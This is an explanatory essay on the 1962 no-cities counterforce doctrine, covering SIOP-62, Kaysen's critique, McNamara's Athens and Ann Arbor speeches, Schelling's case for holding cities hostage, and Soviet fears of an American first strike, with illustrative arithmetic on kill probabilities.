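# Counterforce Targeting and the No-Cities Doctrine: Sparing Cities to Limit Nuclear War

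## The war plan of 1961 and McNamara's proposal of 1962

In 1962 Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under President John F. Kennedy, proposed the no-cities doctrine as a way to limit a nuclear war. If war came, the United States would aim at the enemy's military forces, spare his cities, and keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy those cities later. McNamara hoped that the Soviet Union, with its cities still standing but under threat, would spare American cities in turn, and that the two governments could then stop the war before it ruined both societies. Soviet spokesmen called the idea cover for a surprise attack. Several allies disliked it, and McNamara soon stopped promoting it, though American planners kept much of the targeting. The underlying question was whether a government can believe a rival who promises to fight its armed forces and leave its civilian life alone. The question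 has returned because armed forces, ordinary businesses and the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) now use the same computing infrastructure.

Counterforce targeting means aiming at the enemy's military forces, especially nuclear forces such as bomber bases, missile sites and warhead stores. Countervalue targeting means aiming at what the enemy society values, chiefly cities and industry. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before he uses them, and a second strike is retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. Targeting is connected to timing because a strike on an airfield achieves most if it lands before the bombers have left, and this connection caused much of the trouble with the no-cities idea.

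### Massive retaliation and SIOP-62

In the 1950s the declared American policy was massive retaliation. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, explained in January 1954 that the United States would not try to match every communist army on the ground, but would rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation at a time and place of its own choosing. The policy cost less than keeping large armies in Europe, but it gave a president little guidance about what to do if the threat failed to prevent war.

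The plan for carrying out the threat was the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). Before 1960 the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, and the American commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific made separate atomic war plans, often against the same targets. In August 1960 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, ordered a single plan. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, directed the joint staff in Omaha that wrote it. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961.

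Planners based the targets of the 1961 war plan, SIOP-62, on a Pentagon study that compared three target systems for deterring and winning a general war: military targets alone, cities and industry alone, and an "optimum mix" of both. The study found shortcomings in the first two and no major limitation in the mix, which Eisenhower approved in February 1960. The planners then cut a catalogue of more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for Kennedy. Because one large weapon could destroy several neighbouring installations, about 1,060 aiming points covered the whole list.

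Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working in the White House for McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's National Security Adviser, was a sharp critic of the plan. In the summer of 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was demanding a change in the status of West Berlin, and in August the Berlin Wall went up. On 5 September Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a top-secret memorandum to Kennedy's military representative General Maxwell Taylor, asked whether a president could use SIOP-62 in such a crisis. Decades later the National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains and publishes government records, secured the memorandum's release with some passages cut, and Burr (2001) published it with the replies in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*.

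Kaysen reported that with an hour's warning the United States could launch an alert force of nearly 900 aircraft and missiles carrying almost 1,500 weapons. Given 28 hours, it could launch a full force of about 2,300 vehicles carrying about 3,400 weapons. The Joint Chiefs gave somewhat different counts when they briefed Kennedy eight days later.

| | Kaysen, 5 September 1961 | Joint Chiefs, 13 September 1961 |
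|---|---|---|
| Alert force, vehicles | 874 | 1,004 |
| Alert force, weapons | 1,447 | 1,685 |
| Full force, vehicles | 2,258 | 2,244 |
| Full force, weapons | 3,423 | 3,267 |
| Preparation time for the full force | 28 hours | 14 hours |
| Aiming points | 1,077 | 1,060 |

Part of the gap may come from changes in the forces. The Chiefs told Kennedy that nearly every command had weapons entering or leaving service that year, and that the planners had already assigned targets to systems due to arrive later. The two documents give similar totals for the full force and agree entirely on the plan's structure.

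That structure was a single target list, on which Kaysen counted 295 Soviet and 78 Chinese urban-industrial areas alongside the airfields, missile sites and government control centres. The alert force alone would hit 199 of the Soviet cities. SIOP-62 had numbered options, 16 by Kaysen's count and 14 by the Chiefs', but they differed only in how many bombers and missiles the crews could make ready in the time available. With more warning, more weapons would be sent against the same targets. No option left out the cities. The president could withhold some strikes on the Soviet Union's East European allies, but he had no ready-made way to leave out China if it had stayed out of the war.

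Kaysen wrote that the alert force was expected to kill 37 percent of the Soviet population and the full force 54 percent, including 71 percent of the people in the cities. He thought these figures too low, since they covered only the first 72 hours. A report that the Joint Chiefs sent to McNamara in June 1961 has the same percentages and puts the deaths from the full force at 108 million in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.6 million in Poland, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), an article on the National Security Archive's blog. (The Soviet figure does not quite match the percentage, since 54 percent of the 217 million people in the report would be about 117 million.) The Chiefs also estimated in the report that even a pre-emptive American attack, launched because a Soviet attack seemed imminent, would severely damage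 only 42 percent of the Soviet strategic attack forces. By these estimates, the United States could kill half the Soviet population and the Soviet Union would still be able to destroy American cities.

### What Soviet missiles changed

Massive retaliation made sense as a threat while the Soviet Union had no good way of hitting back at the United States. Bombers took hours to arrive, and defenders could shoot some of them down. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could cross the Arctic in about half an hour, and nobody had a defence against it. If an American president answered a Soviet move in Europe by executing the war plan, he would now be accepting the loss of American cities, so Soviet leaders could reasonably doubt that he would do it.

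Kaysen used Berlin to illustrate the doubt. American contingency plans called for ground operations of increasing size to reopen the roads to the city. If the Soviets beat back each one, the next step was SIOP-62. Kaysen asked whether killing more than a third of the Soviet population was the right response to the failure of a three-division attack, and whether the president would be ready to order it.

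The Soviet missile force was tiny in 1961, but this argument did not require a large one. That September, American intelligence estimated that Moscow had only about 20 launch pads, though General Power disbelieved the estimate, and Kaysen allowed for at most eight ICBM sites. But Kaysen also wrote that "in thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill." He calculated that a few megatons on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people, because New York and Chicago were so densely populated.

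Missiles also threatened the American forces. McNamara told Congress in 1961 that the main danger, until recently an attack by bombers, would within a year or two be a surprise attack by large numbers of ICBMs. Most American weapons were on bombers at known airfields, and Kaysen observed that few of the bombers might get off the ground if the warning came too late. Commanders with vulnerable weapons have a strong reason to launch everything at once. A plan for fighting in stages would need weapons that could survive an attack, and in 1961 the United States had only a modest number, mainly Polaris missiles on submarines.

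### Kaufmann's briefing, Kaysen's raid and the Chiefs' reply

In February 1961, soon after McNamara took office, William Kaufmann briefed him at the Pentagon on an alternative to the existing war plan, which offered only one option. Kaufmann was a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. He argued that the United States should direct its first blow at Soviet nuclear forces and avoid Soviet cities, while a protected reserve kept those cities under threat. The Soviet leaders would then still have something to lose, and so a reason to spare American cities. McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company, had no background in nuclear strategy. Fred Kaplan's history of the nuclear strategists, *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), treats the briefing as the start of his conversion to the idea.

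Kaysen reached much the same position in September and calculated how many aircraft it would require. He proposed that the United States be ready to start a general war if the fighting over Berlin went badly, with an attack on the smallest possible list of targets. He counted 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases and 16 aiming points at ICBM sites, 88 in all. He left the staging bases for later, so the first wave had 62 targets. Of these, 21 were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both within 20 minutes, so 41 bombers would be enough. Allowing for the loss of a quarter of the aircraft on the way, he arrived at 55, which would fly low and scattered to avoid detection. He guessed that such a raid would kill fewer than a million people, and perhaps not many more than 500,000.

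The rest of the American force would be held in reserve. SIOP-62 provided no reserve except bombers that returned and could fly again. Kaysen thought a reserve essential because it would threaten the Soviet cities while Washington told Khrushchev that it would keep hitting only military targets unless he struck cities. He also noticed that the SIOP-62 planners assumed the Soviets would attack cities whatever the Americans did, and never considered that Soviet targeting might depend on American targeting. The no-cities doctrine rests on that possibility, which Kaysen did not claim to have proved. He called it "a matter of speculation" whether the incentives to spare cities would be strong enough or would reach Moscow in time.

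In the briefing of 13 September, the Joint Chiefs conceded that a president could order the bombers not to attack cities directly, but they raised three objections. The planners had built SIOP-62 to be carried out as a whole, with the first aircraft clearing a way through the air defences for those behind them, and nobody could rework it quickly once the order had gone out. Most of the weapons, if held back, might not survive to be used later. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aiming points were already military, many of them close to towns, so the Chiefs doubted that the Soviets could tell an attack on forces from an attack on everything, even if Washington told them which it was. In October their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, defended SIOP-62 as far better than any earlier plan. He accepted the need for what he called controlled response, the use of nuclear weapons in chosen stages with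 pauses, but argued that the forces were still too vulnerable for it. He promised more flexibility in the next plan, SIOP-63.

The objection about survival was the strongest of these in 1961 and the one that new weapons could remove. In January 1962 McNamara told Congress that a bomber could not be "held in reserve to be used in a controlled and deliberate way", because it depended on warning and had to leave early. He said that for the price of one wing of B-52 bombers, the United States could buy and run six Polaris submarines or 250 Minuteman missiles in hardened, dispersed silos. Better American missiles could not settle the doubt about whether the Soviets could recognise restraint, because they would not improve what a Soviet commander could see. Meanwhile the staff in Omaha prepared SIOP-63 with five alternative strikes. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of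 Overkill* presents this as a response to McNamara's search for alternatives to attacking cities.

### Athens, 5 May 1962

In public, McNamara moved toward the doctrine gradually. In February 1962 he told the American Bar Association in Chicago that the United States might have to retaliate with a single massive attack, might knock out enemy bases before they could fire a second salvo, or might use its forces "as a bargaining weapon" by threatening further attack. He said he was making no advance commitment about doctrine or targets. He wanted a command system that could survive an attack and leave the president a choice.

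McNamara went further in a secret speech on 5 May 1962, at a meeting of NATO's foreign and defence ministers in Athens. The public communiqué from the meeting, which ran from 4 to 6 May, covered the American commitment of Polaris submarines to the alliance and new guidelines on the role of nuclear weapons (NATO, 1962). The speech's central paragraph appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a collection of his statements compiled by the Chiefs' staff. In that paragraph he told the ministers that the main military objective in a nuclear war arising from a major attack on the alliance should be to destroy the enemy's military forces while attempting to preserve the fabric and integrity of allied society.

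He added that American studies had found serious limitations, both for deterrence and for fighting a war, in any strategy of attacking only cities "or a mixture of civil and military targets". The optimum mix was such a mixture, and SIOP-62, which was based on it, was still in force. He was therefore telling his allies that the concept behind their protection was a poor one. He supported the point with estimates of the deaths in each kind of war.

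### Ann Arbor, 16 June 1962

Six weeks later he made the argument in public, in a commencement address at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. Copies of the speech carry different dates. The widely used abridged text, *“No Cities” Speech by Sec. of Defense McNamara* (1962), is dated 9 July, and the extracts reprinted by the Air & Space Forces Association, *McNamara's “No Cities” Speech* (1962), are dated 9 June. The Joint Chiefs' paper of 1966, compiled in the Pentagon from the official record, dates the address to 16 June 1962, as historians usually do. There is no good reason to prefer either of the other dates.

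The speech was mainly about NATO, and its famous passage is only two paragraphs long. McNamara began that passage by saying that a surprise nuclear attack would not be rational for any enemy, but that war could still come because governments misjudge one another. He said the alliance therefore needed a strategy for fighting such a war. The United States had concluded that "to the extent feasible" it should approach a general nuclear war much as it had approached conventional operations in the past, with the enemy's forces rather than his civilian population as the principal objective.

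The qualification in that sentence is large, since planners would decide what was feasible. The sentence refers to "a major attack on the Alliance", and McNamara did not say that the attack had to be nuclear. On a plain reading, the policy covered a war in which the Soviet army marched west and the United States used nuclear weapons first. The sentence also gave the enemy's civilians more prominence than they had at Athens. There, in the paragraph the Chiefs preserved, McNamara had spoken of preserving allied society. Sparing Russians was a means in both speeches, but at Ann Arbor it sounded more like an end in itself.

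He then said that the strength and nature of the alliance's forces would leave it, even after a massive surprise attack, with "sufficient reserve striking power to destroy an enemy society if driven to it." This claim depended on hardware more than any other in the proposal, and he described the Polaris force as especially well suited to the job because an enemy could not easily find it. The reserve also preserved the older threat against Soviet cities, since McNamara promised only that the United States would not begin with them, not that it would spare them whatever happened.

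McNamara said the reserve gave an opponent "the strongest imaginable incentive" to leave American cities alone. An enemy would have this incentive only while its own cities were intact and within reach of American weapons, because it could still lose them. McNamara did not explain how a Soviet government under nuclear attack would know that the attack was limited, or on what terms the fighting would stop.

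His last requirement was central control. He argued that the targets in a general nuclear war formed an indivisible system, and that the best hope lay in one centrally directed campaign against all the enemy's vital nuclear capabilities, with the reserves under the same direction. The logic is hard to fault on its own terms, because a single allied bomber over a Soviet city could end the restraint the scheme was meant to produce. It also meant that America's allies should not have nuclear forces able to act alone. Britain had such a force and France was building one, and McNamara caused offence in both countries by calling small independent forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He said that using such a force against the cities of a major nuclear power would be close to suicide.

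McNamara told the graduates that even with superior forces and a strategy of controlled response, everyone in the alliance would almost certainly suffer deeply in a major nuclear war. He wanted the allies to pay for stronger conventional armies rather than rely on nuclear weapons for most of the conflicts likely to arise in Europe.

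## How sparing cities was meant to keep a nuclear war negotiable

A few strategists, most of them at RAND or close to it, had already worked on how Moscow would recognise American restraint and how the fighting would stop, two problems that McNamara left open at Ann Arbor. They started from the premise that a government can threaten to destroy a city only while the city is still standing.

### Cities as hostages

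The political scientist Bernard Brodie began to argue for sparing Soviet cities after the Air Force asked him to review its target lists at the start of the 1950s, as Fred Kaplan recounts in his history of the nuclear strategists. He thought fear of further bombs might influence Soviet leaders more than the bombs already dropped.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, drew up a table of possible wars in which between 2 million and 160 million Americans died and the economy took between one and 100 years to recover. He called these outcomes tragic but distinguishable. If every nuclear war were equally bad, neither government would have anything left to save once one began, so they would have nothing to bargain about.

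William Kaufmann argued in his 1954 essay "The Requirements of Deterrence" that an enemy would not believe a threat if carrying it out would do the threatener more harm than the issue was worth. The plan in his briefing to McNamara addressed this problem, since striking only Soviet forces was less suicidal than striking everything.

Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, wrote the fullest account of the bargain, first in "Controlled Response and Strategic Warfare" (1965), a pamphlet for the Institute for Strategic Studies in London, and then in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In the book, he wrote that "cities strategy" would be as good a name as "no-cities strategy", because McNamara was proposing to pay attention to cities at last. He argued that destroying a Soviet city at once would throw away the main threat that might bring Moscow to terms, if American weapons could destroy it just as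 easily twelve or forty-eight hours later and its loss would hardly weaken Soviet forces in the meantime. He found the same advice in Thucydides, where King Archidamus of Sparta tells his countrymen to treat the enemy's farmland as a hostage and spare it as long as they can, since an enemy with nothing left to lose would be harder to deal with.

This argument for sparing cities rests on a distinction between taking something by force and making someone give it up. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that brute force succeeds when a government uses it, whereas the power to hurt works best "when held in reserve".

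### From the first strikes to a cease-fire

If a Soviet attack in Europe led to nuclear war, the United States would, under the no-cities doctrine, begin by firing at bomber bases, missile sites and warhead stores. The purpose was damage limitation, which means reducing one's own losses by destroying enemy weapons or by defences. The strikes would also show that Washington was serious. Schelling accepted that a threat to cities might need some actual damage to be credible, and he thought it better to inflict that damage in a campaign against military forces than in a cold-blooded attack on a few towns as a demonstration.

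The United States would meanwhile keep its reserve aimed at Soviet cities, and these weapons did not need to be accurate. The journalist Stewart Alsop interviewed McNamara and many of his staff for a *Saturday Evening Post* article of 1 December 1962, which the CIA (1962) circulated internally. He described the Polaris missiles as essentially weapons against cities because of their limited range and accuracy. Planners could therefore use the accurate weapons against Soviet forces and hold back the others.

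The Soviet leaders' cities would be intact but under threat, and they would presumably have weapons left too. Schelling criticised accounts in which the side with more weapons at this point wins, as if a driver with his whole family in the car must give way in a collision to a driver with only part of his. He wrote that one side might be able to destroy two thirds of the other while risking a third of itself, without being sure of getting its terms. He thought the two sides might still attack some of each other's cities, as each government tried to show that it could bear the pain.

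A pause in the fighting would give the governments a chance to talk, but somebody would have to arrange it. Nobody can recall a missile in flight. Bombers in the air burn fuel, and if they land to refuel during a truce, they may be vulnerable on the ground when the war resumes. Schelling concluded that both sides had to prepare for the end of a nuclear war before it started, and that the way it ended could matter more than the way it began. Without such preparation, a beaten government that wanted to surrender might be unable to communicate the offer or prove that it was sincere.

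Last come the terms. A blog post, Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), reprints long passages in which Schelling listed what the two sides might have to settle:

- how to fight the rest of the war, including which places to leave alone;
- how to stop it, and what to do with the remaining weapons;
- who has authority to speak for the enemy country;
- what happens in the region where the fighting began;
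- longer-term disarmament and inspection;
- the political status of the countries involved.

Only the simplest of these seemed achievable in the time available, and he thought a crude cease-fire, perhaps no more than a pause that nobody broke, had the best chance. He also saw a dilemma in targeting the Soviet high command. Destroying it might make Soviet forces fight less well, but it would leave nobody who could order them to stop. He declined to settle the question without technical knowledge of the Soviet command system.

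Some supporters thought McNamara had misdescribed his own scheme by comparing nuclear war with conventional operations. *Arms Control and the Challenge of Peace* (Kelly, 1962), a collection of papers for a speech, includes two *New Republic* articles on the doctrine. In one, dated 10 September 1962, Robert Osgood, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that armies in conventional wars had tried to destroy the enemy's forces completely. The bargain could work only if both sides stopped well before either had disarmed the other. Osgood wanted measured strikes and a quick political settlement.

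### Disarming an enemy and deterring him

Osgood's complaint exposes a confusion that ran through the whole debate. Attacking enemy forces and sparing enemy cities sounded like a single policy, and Schelling's main contribution was to separate them. A government attacks enemy weapons so that the enemy cannot use them, and it spares enemy cities so that the enemy will choose not to use the weapons it still has. Either policy could make sense without the other. A government with no useful military targets would still have reason to spare the enemy's cities.

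Michael Brower, who taught political economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in an article dated 30 July 1962 that only the stronger power could want a nuclear war that spared cities. He imagined 200 American missiles against 100 Soviet ones. If the Soviets fired 75 at American missiles and did very well, they might destroy 50. The United States would then have 150 left and the Soviet Union 25, so the American advantage would have grown from two to one to six to one. If instead the Americans fired first, using 150 missiles to destroy 90 Soviet ones, Moscow would be unlikely to fire its last ten at empty silos. Brower thought that it might surrender or might strike American cities.

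The arithmetic correctly shows why a Soviet general would not want to trade missile for missile, but it gives him no reason to attack cities. Schelling answered that if the Soviets only wanted to get rid of missiles that were no use against American forces, they might as well fire them at their own cities, because firing them at American cities would lead to much the same destruction at home. A side too weak to disarm its enemy survives only if the enemy chooses to spare it, and it can influence that choice only with weapons it has not yet used. Holding cities hostage, as the doctrine proposed, should therefore appeal to the weaker side at least as much as to the stronger. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's General Counsel, made a similar distinction in December 1962, when he said that avoiding cities did not amount to a disarming first strike and that the United States could refrain from attacking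 cities whichever side had used nuclear weapons first.

In practice, attacking the enemy's forces makes it harder to bargain with him by sparing his cities. The attack creates confusion and may destroy the communications through which he would learn that his cities are safe. It also pressures him to act quickly, because he may soon lose the weapons he could use to threaten American cities.

### When sparing cities pays

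A simple inequality illustrates when the bargain holds. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from Schelling or the other strategists. Let V be the value one side places on its own cities. Let p_spare be the chance that those cities survive the war if that side spares its rival's cities, and p_hit the chance that they survive if it hits the rival's cities. Let G be whatever it gains by hitting them, such as a weaker enemy economy or satisfied anger.

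If it spares the rival's cities it can expect p_spare × V. If it hits them it can expect p_hit × V + G. Sparing is the better choice when

(p_spare − p_hit) × V > G.

Set V at 100 and, to begin with, G at 10.

| Situation | p_spare | p_hit | (p_spare − p_hit) × V | G | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival answers restraint with restraint | 0.70 | 0.10 | 60 | 10 | Spare |
| The rival will probably attack cities in any case | 0.15 | 0.10 | 5 | 10 | Hit |
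| The rival has too little left to do much harm | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 | 10 | Hit |
| The rival may show restraint, but this side is about to lose its weapons | 0.40 | 0.10 | 30 | 40 | Hit |

With V at 100 and G at 10, the two chances must differ by more than 0.10. A government that values its cities highly still gains nothing by sparing the enemy's if it expects to lose its own whatever it does. Kaysen noticed that the SIOP-62 planners had assumed the Soviets would attack cities regardless. On that assumption the two chances are equal, and any gain at all is a reason to hit the enemy's cities.

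Restraint also fails when a side feels safe, as in the third row, because a successful counterforce campaign can remove the attacker's own reason to keep sparing cities. In the fourth row, a side under attack may decide to use its weapons before it loses them, which raises G. The inequality covers only the choice between sparing and hitting cities, not the terms of a settlement. Schelling thought no calculation could predict those terms, and he compared the contest to two parents who have each kidnapped the other's children.

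### Four conditions for the bargain

The gap between the two chances stays wide only if four conditions hold. Each side must be able to separate military targets from civilian ones in a way the other can see. The withheld reserve must survive and stay under control. The rival must be able to see restraint and return it. The rival must also expect the restraint to last.

If military targets stand next to cities, an enemy who aims only at forces will destroy cities anyway, and p_spare falls towards p_hit. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told a congressional committee in April 1961 that many American missile bases were "right close to our cities" and that nobody watching the missiles arrive could tell what the enemy had meant to hit. Brower added two other kinds of target near cities: civilian airports, to which bombers could disperse, and anti-aircraft missiles, which an attacker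 would want to destroy before sending in his own bombers. The United States had put most of its Minuteman missiles in thinly populated country, but Schelling noted that it had not gone to the expense of moving its bomber bases. He also considered whether the Soviet Union might deliberately place missiles near its cities so that the Americans could not fight a clean war against it. He thought this a bad idea even for Moscow, since it would make Soviet weapons somewhat safer without making the destruction of cities any more sensible.

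A reserve keeps p_hit low because a side that strikes the enemy's cities first would lose its own cities to the enemy's reserve. One of McNamara's advisers explained the point to Alsop with two duellists who each aim for the other's shoulder to avoid a killing. If one man aims for the shoulder and the other for the heart, the first needs a second bullet. Alsop reported a Pentagon rule of thumb that the Soviets would need eight missiles to destroy one American missile in a hardened silo. More than 800 such American missiles were due by the end of 1964, so an attack on all of them would take about 6,400, at a time when the Soviet Union had only just brought its hundredth long-range missile into service. By this measure the condition was becoming easy for the United States to meet. It was less clear whether anyone could control the surviving weapons, and a reserve would not protect cities if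 frightened officers fired it on their own authority. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling had asked for forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory".

The doctrine's weakest point was that it needed the enemy to notice American restraint and respond to it. Enemies in earlier wars had customs for communicating, such as respect for white flags and emissaries, which Schelling discussed in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, but no such customs existed for nuclear war. Schelling thought sparing cities would work best if the enemy knew what had and had not happened, controlled his own forces, could see the pattern in American actions and was eventually in direct communication with Washington. Brower asked how Kennedy or Khrushchev, talking through static and interpreters,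 could convince the other that a 48-hour cease-fire offer was not a trick to refuel and reload the bombers.

McNamara himself had doubted that the Soviets would spare American cities. Brower quoted his February 1962 testimony to a House subcommittee, in which he said he could imagine them doing so but did not suggest it was "highly probable". Three months earlier he had thought cities at least as likely to be attacked as military targets. Brower believed McNamara later changed his mind for convenience, to suit the timing of the NATO meetings. A kinder reading is possible, because the doctrine aimed to change Soviet behaviour, and an estimate made beforehand does not show that it could not. Still, the administration's own estimate of p_spare was low when it adopted the idea.

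Finally, p_spare is the chance that cities survive to the end of the war, so it falls as the war goes on. If restraint has a 90 percent chance of holding through each exchange of fire, the chance that it holds through ten is about 35 percent. At 80 percent per exchange it is about 11 percent, barely above the p_hit of 0.10 in the table, and a government that expects restraint to break down may decide not to wait. Threats of total retaliation lower the expected chance further. On 22 October 1962, announcing the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy said that any nuclear missile launched from the island at a country in the Western hemisphere would require "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". In Isegoria's extract *Nations have been known to bluff*, Schelling contrasted this with the controlled response that McNamara had explained less than six months earlier. Soviet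 planners had to decide which of these conflicting statements to believe.

### Whether limits make war more likely

Schelling recalled that peace groups accused McNamara of making war acceptable, while some military men accused him of weakening deterrence by making war look less terrible to the Soviets. Both groups thought a government would be more willing to risk a war it expected to survive.

Brower, who developed the argument most fully, believed that the administration wanted the doctrine largely because of Berlin. Western troops could probably not reopen the roads there by conventional means, so Washington needed a nuclear threat that was not plainly suicidal. Kahn had called this kind of threat Type II. In a passage quoted by the Hudson Institute, which he helped to found, he distinguished Type I deterrence, which aims to prevent a direct attack on the United States, from Type II,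 which uses strategic threats to deter other very provocative acts. Brower objected that whatever made a Type II threat more plausible also made someone more likely to carry it out. He added that a force able to destroy Soviet missiles would make Moscow fear a first strike, and that Soviet leaders might then attack pre-emptively in a crisis. He thought the force would also speed up the arms race and give the Soviets a reason to refuse inspectors, who might find the missile sites.

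Morton Halperin, a young Harvard specialist in arms control, wrote the last of the magazine's four pieces on the subject, "The 'No Cities' Doctrine", published on 8 October 1962. The previous December, the Harvard Crimson's *Necessity of First Strike Increases Threat of War, Halperin Asserts* (1961) had reported his view that the most realistic way to reduce the danger of general nuclear war was to remove the incentive to strike first. By that test, the danger in McNamara's proposal came from aiming accurate missiles at vulnerable enemy missiles, which gives both sides a reason to strike first, and not from sparing cities.

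Brodie had already noted the difficulty in *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959). He granted that, before a war, a government deters best if the enemy expects it to respond with irrational vengeance, although carrying out that vengeance afterwards would do the government no good. The title of a 1967 review of Schelling's book in *World Politics*, *Weakening the Belief in General War*, summarizes the objection.

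The reply was that war might come anyway. Osgood thought Kennedy's basic motive was to have some rational choice left if a war began through technical accident, human error or Soviet miscalculation, and he considered it a moral duty not to give up even a slight chance of sparing cities. Schelling added that nuclear war was frightening enough to deter anyone who was not desperate, and that making it somewhat less frightening would hardly tempt people to try it. He argued that in a severe crisis, the belief that a war could be stopped might even restrain a government otherwise about to strike first.

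Osgood also responded to the fear of a pre-emptive Soviet attack. He argued that the United States could virtually destroy the Soviet Union even after such an attack, so a Soviet leader who expected an American strike would do better to wait and hope he was wrong. This argument is good if the leader expected total retaliation, but weaker if he believed McNamara's promise to answer an attack on American forces by striking Soviet forces and sparing Soviet cities. A leader who trusted that promise had less to fear from striking first.

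Whether limits would save lives on balance depended on how many deaths they prevented in a war and how much they raised the chance of one. If they halved the expected deaths, they would save lives unless they also doubled the chance of war. If they prevented only a quarter of the deaths, a one-third rise in the chance of war would cancel the benefit. Nobody in 1962 could estimate either figure confidently. Brower expected city-sparing to collapse early in a real war, which would make the saving small. By Osgood's account, the doctrine's architects claimed that it might save tens of millions of American lives. Osgood himself warned that European governments in NATO might treat the doctrine as a tidier form of massive retaliation and an excuse not to build up their armies. He thought it should settle only how to use nuclear weapons, not when.

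That rule is sensible but hard to keep, because a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons will ask how bad the war is likely to be. The answer depended more on Soviet behaviour than on Washington's plans. Schelling thought that the Soviet leaders scorned restraint in peacetime because they lost nothing by it, and that they would reconsider on the brink of war.

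## Why Moscow read the proposal as preparation for a first strike

Soviet critics replied to McNamara that a government planning to destroy its enemy's missiles must mean to fire first, because a missile can't be destroyed on the ground after it has launched. They added a good deal of propaganda, but the claim rested on arithmetic that applies to any two nuclear powers and gave the weaker one a reason to worry whatever McNamara's motives were.

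### One warhead against one missile site

The lethal radius (LR) is the distance within which an explosion destroys its target. It is large for bombers parked in the open and much smaller for a missile in a concrete silo. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aiming point within which half the warheads land. If the misses scatter evenly in every direction along a bell curve with spread σ, a warhead lands within a distance R of the aiming point with probability 1 − exp(−R²/2σ²). This equals one half when R is the CEP, so 2σ² must equal CEP²/ln 2. Putting LR in place of R then gives the single-shot kill probability:

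p = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. The chance is about 94 percent when the radius is twice the CEP and about 16 percent when it is half the CEP. A planner would then multiply these figures by the missile's reliability.

Because the formula squares the ratio, accuracy matters more than explosive power. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so halving the CEP improves the odds as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. A country with inaccurate missiles must either build enormous warheads or aim at targets larger than missile sites, such as cities.

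An attacker can also fire several warheads at each target. If he sends n of them at each of N targets, he should expect this many targets to survive:

N × (1 − p)^n

If each warhead has a one-half chance of destroying its target, attacking 300 targets with one warhead each leaves 150 survivors on average. Two warheads each leave 75, and four leave about 19. The Pentagon's rule of thumb in 1962, eight Soviet missiles for every American silo, implies that each missile had about a one-quarter chance of destroying its target, if the planners had in mind a 90 percent chance of destroying the silo. These calculations treat each shot as independent of the others, which overstates the attacker's success, because if he has the wrong position for a silo, all his warheads will miss it.

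### Five thousand warheads against three hundred

In 1986 McNamara recalled that at the time of the Cuban missile crisis, four months after Ann Arbor, the United States had roughly 5,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union roughly 300. Suppose that American counterforce strikes destroy 90 percent of the weapons they attack, and treat each Soviet warhead as a separate target. If the Soviet Union fires F warheads before the American strike lands, the number it can use in the whole war is

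F + 0.1 × (300 − F)

| Soviet warheads fired before the American strike | Left to attack | Destroyed | Survivors | Total the Soviet Union can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 120 |
| 200 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 210 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

If the United States strikes first, it destroys 270 of the Soviet Union's 300 warheads and faces the remaining 30. If the Soviet Union has already fired 200, the same American weapons can destroy only 90 of the 100 that are left. An American president would still want to destroy those 90, since each might otherwise hit a city. But the counterforce weapons destroy three times as many warheads if he strikes first, and none if he waits until the Soviet Union has fired everything.

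The 90 percent figure is generous. At the 42 percent the Joint Chiefs estimated in 1961, 174 of the 300 warheads would survive. Better missiles and better reconnaissance would raise the percentage, and the United States was buying both.

A Soviet commander who expected an American strike would see that each warhead he held back had a one in ten chance of surviving. Attacking American forces would not solve the problem. If each of his 300 warheads had a 90 percent chance of destroying one American warhead, about 4,730 American warheads would remain. He could do better against crowded bomber bases, where one explosion might destroy dozens of weapons, but he could not reach submarines at sea or bombers already in the air. Against cities, 300 warheads were a large force, since Kaysen estimated that even a few megatons would kill millions of Americans. The weaker side therefore has a reason to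 use its weapons early, and a small, inaccurate force can do the most damage by attacking cities.

This does not prove that Soviet leaders would have fired at cities. As Schelling pointed out, a government whose own cities are intact has a strong reason not to start an exchange of attacks on cities, even if it has only 30 warheads left. But the no-cities doctrine required Moscow to hold back while the United States destroyed the weapons Moscow could use to threaten American cities. During the attack, a Soviet leader would have had to believe that it would stop short of disarming him, or that 30 warheads would be enough to protect him.

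### The public replies of 1962 and 1963

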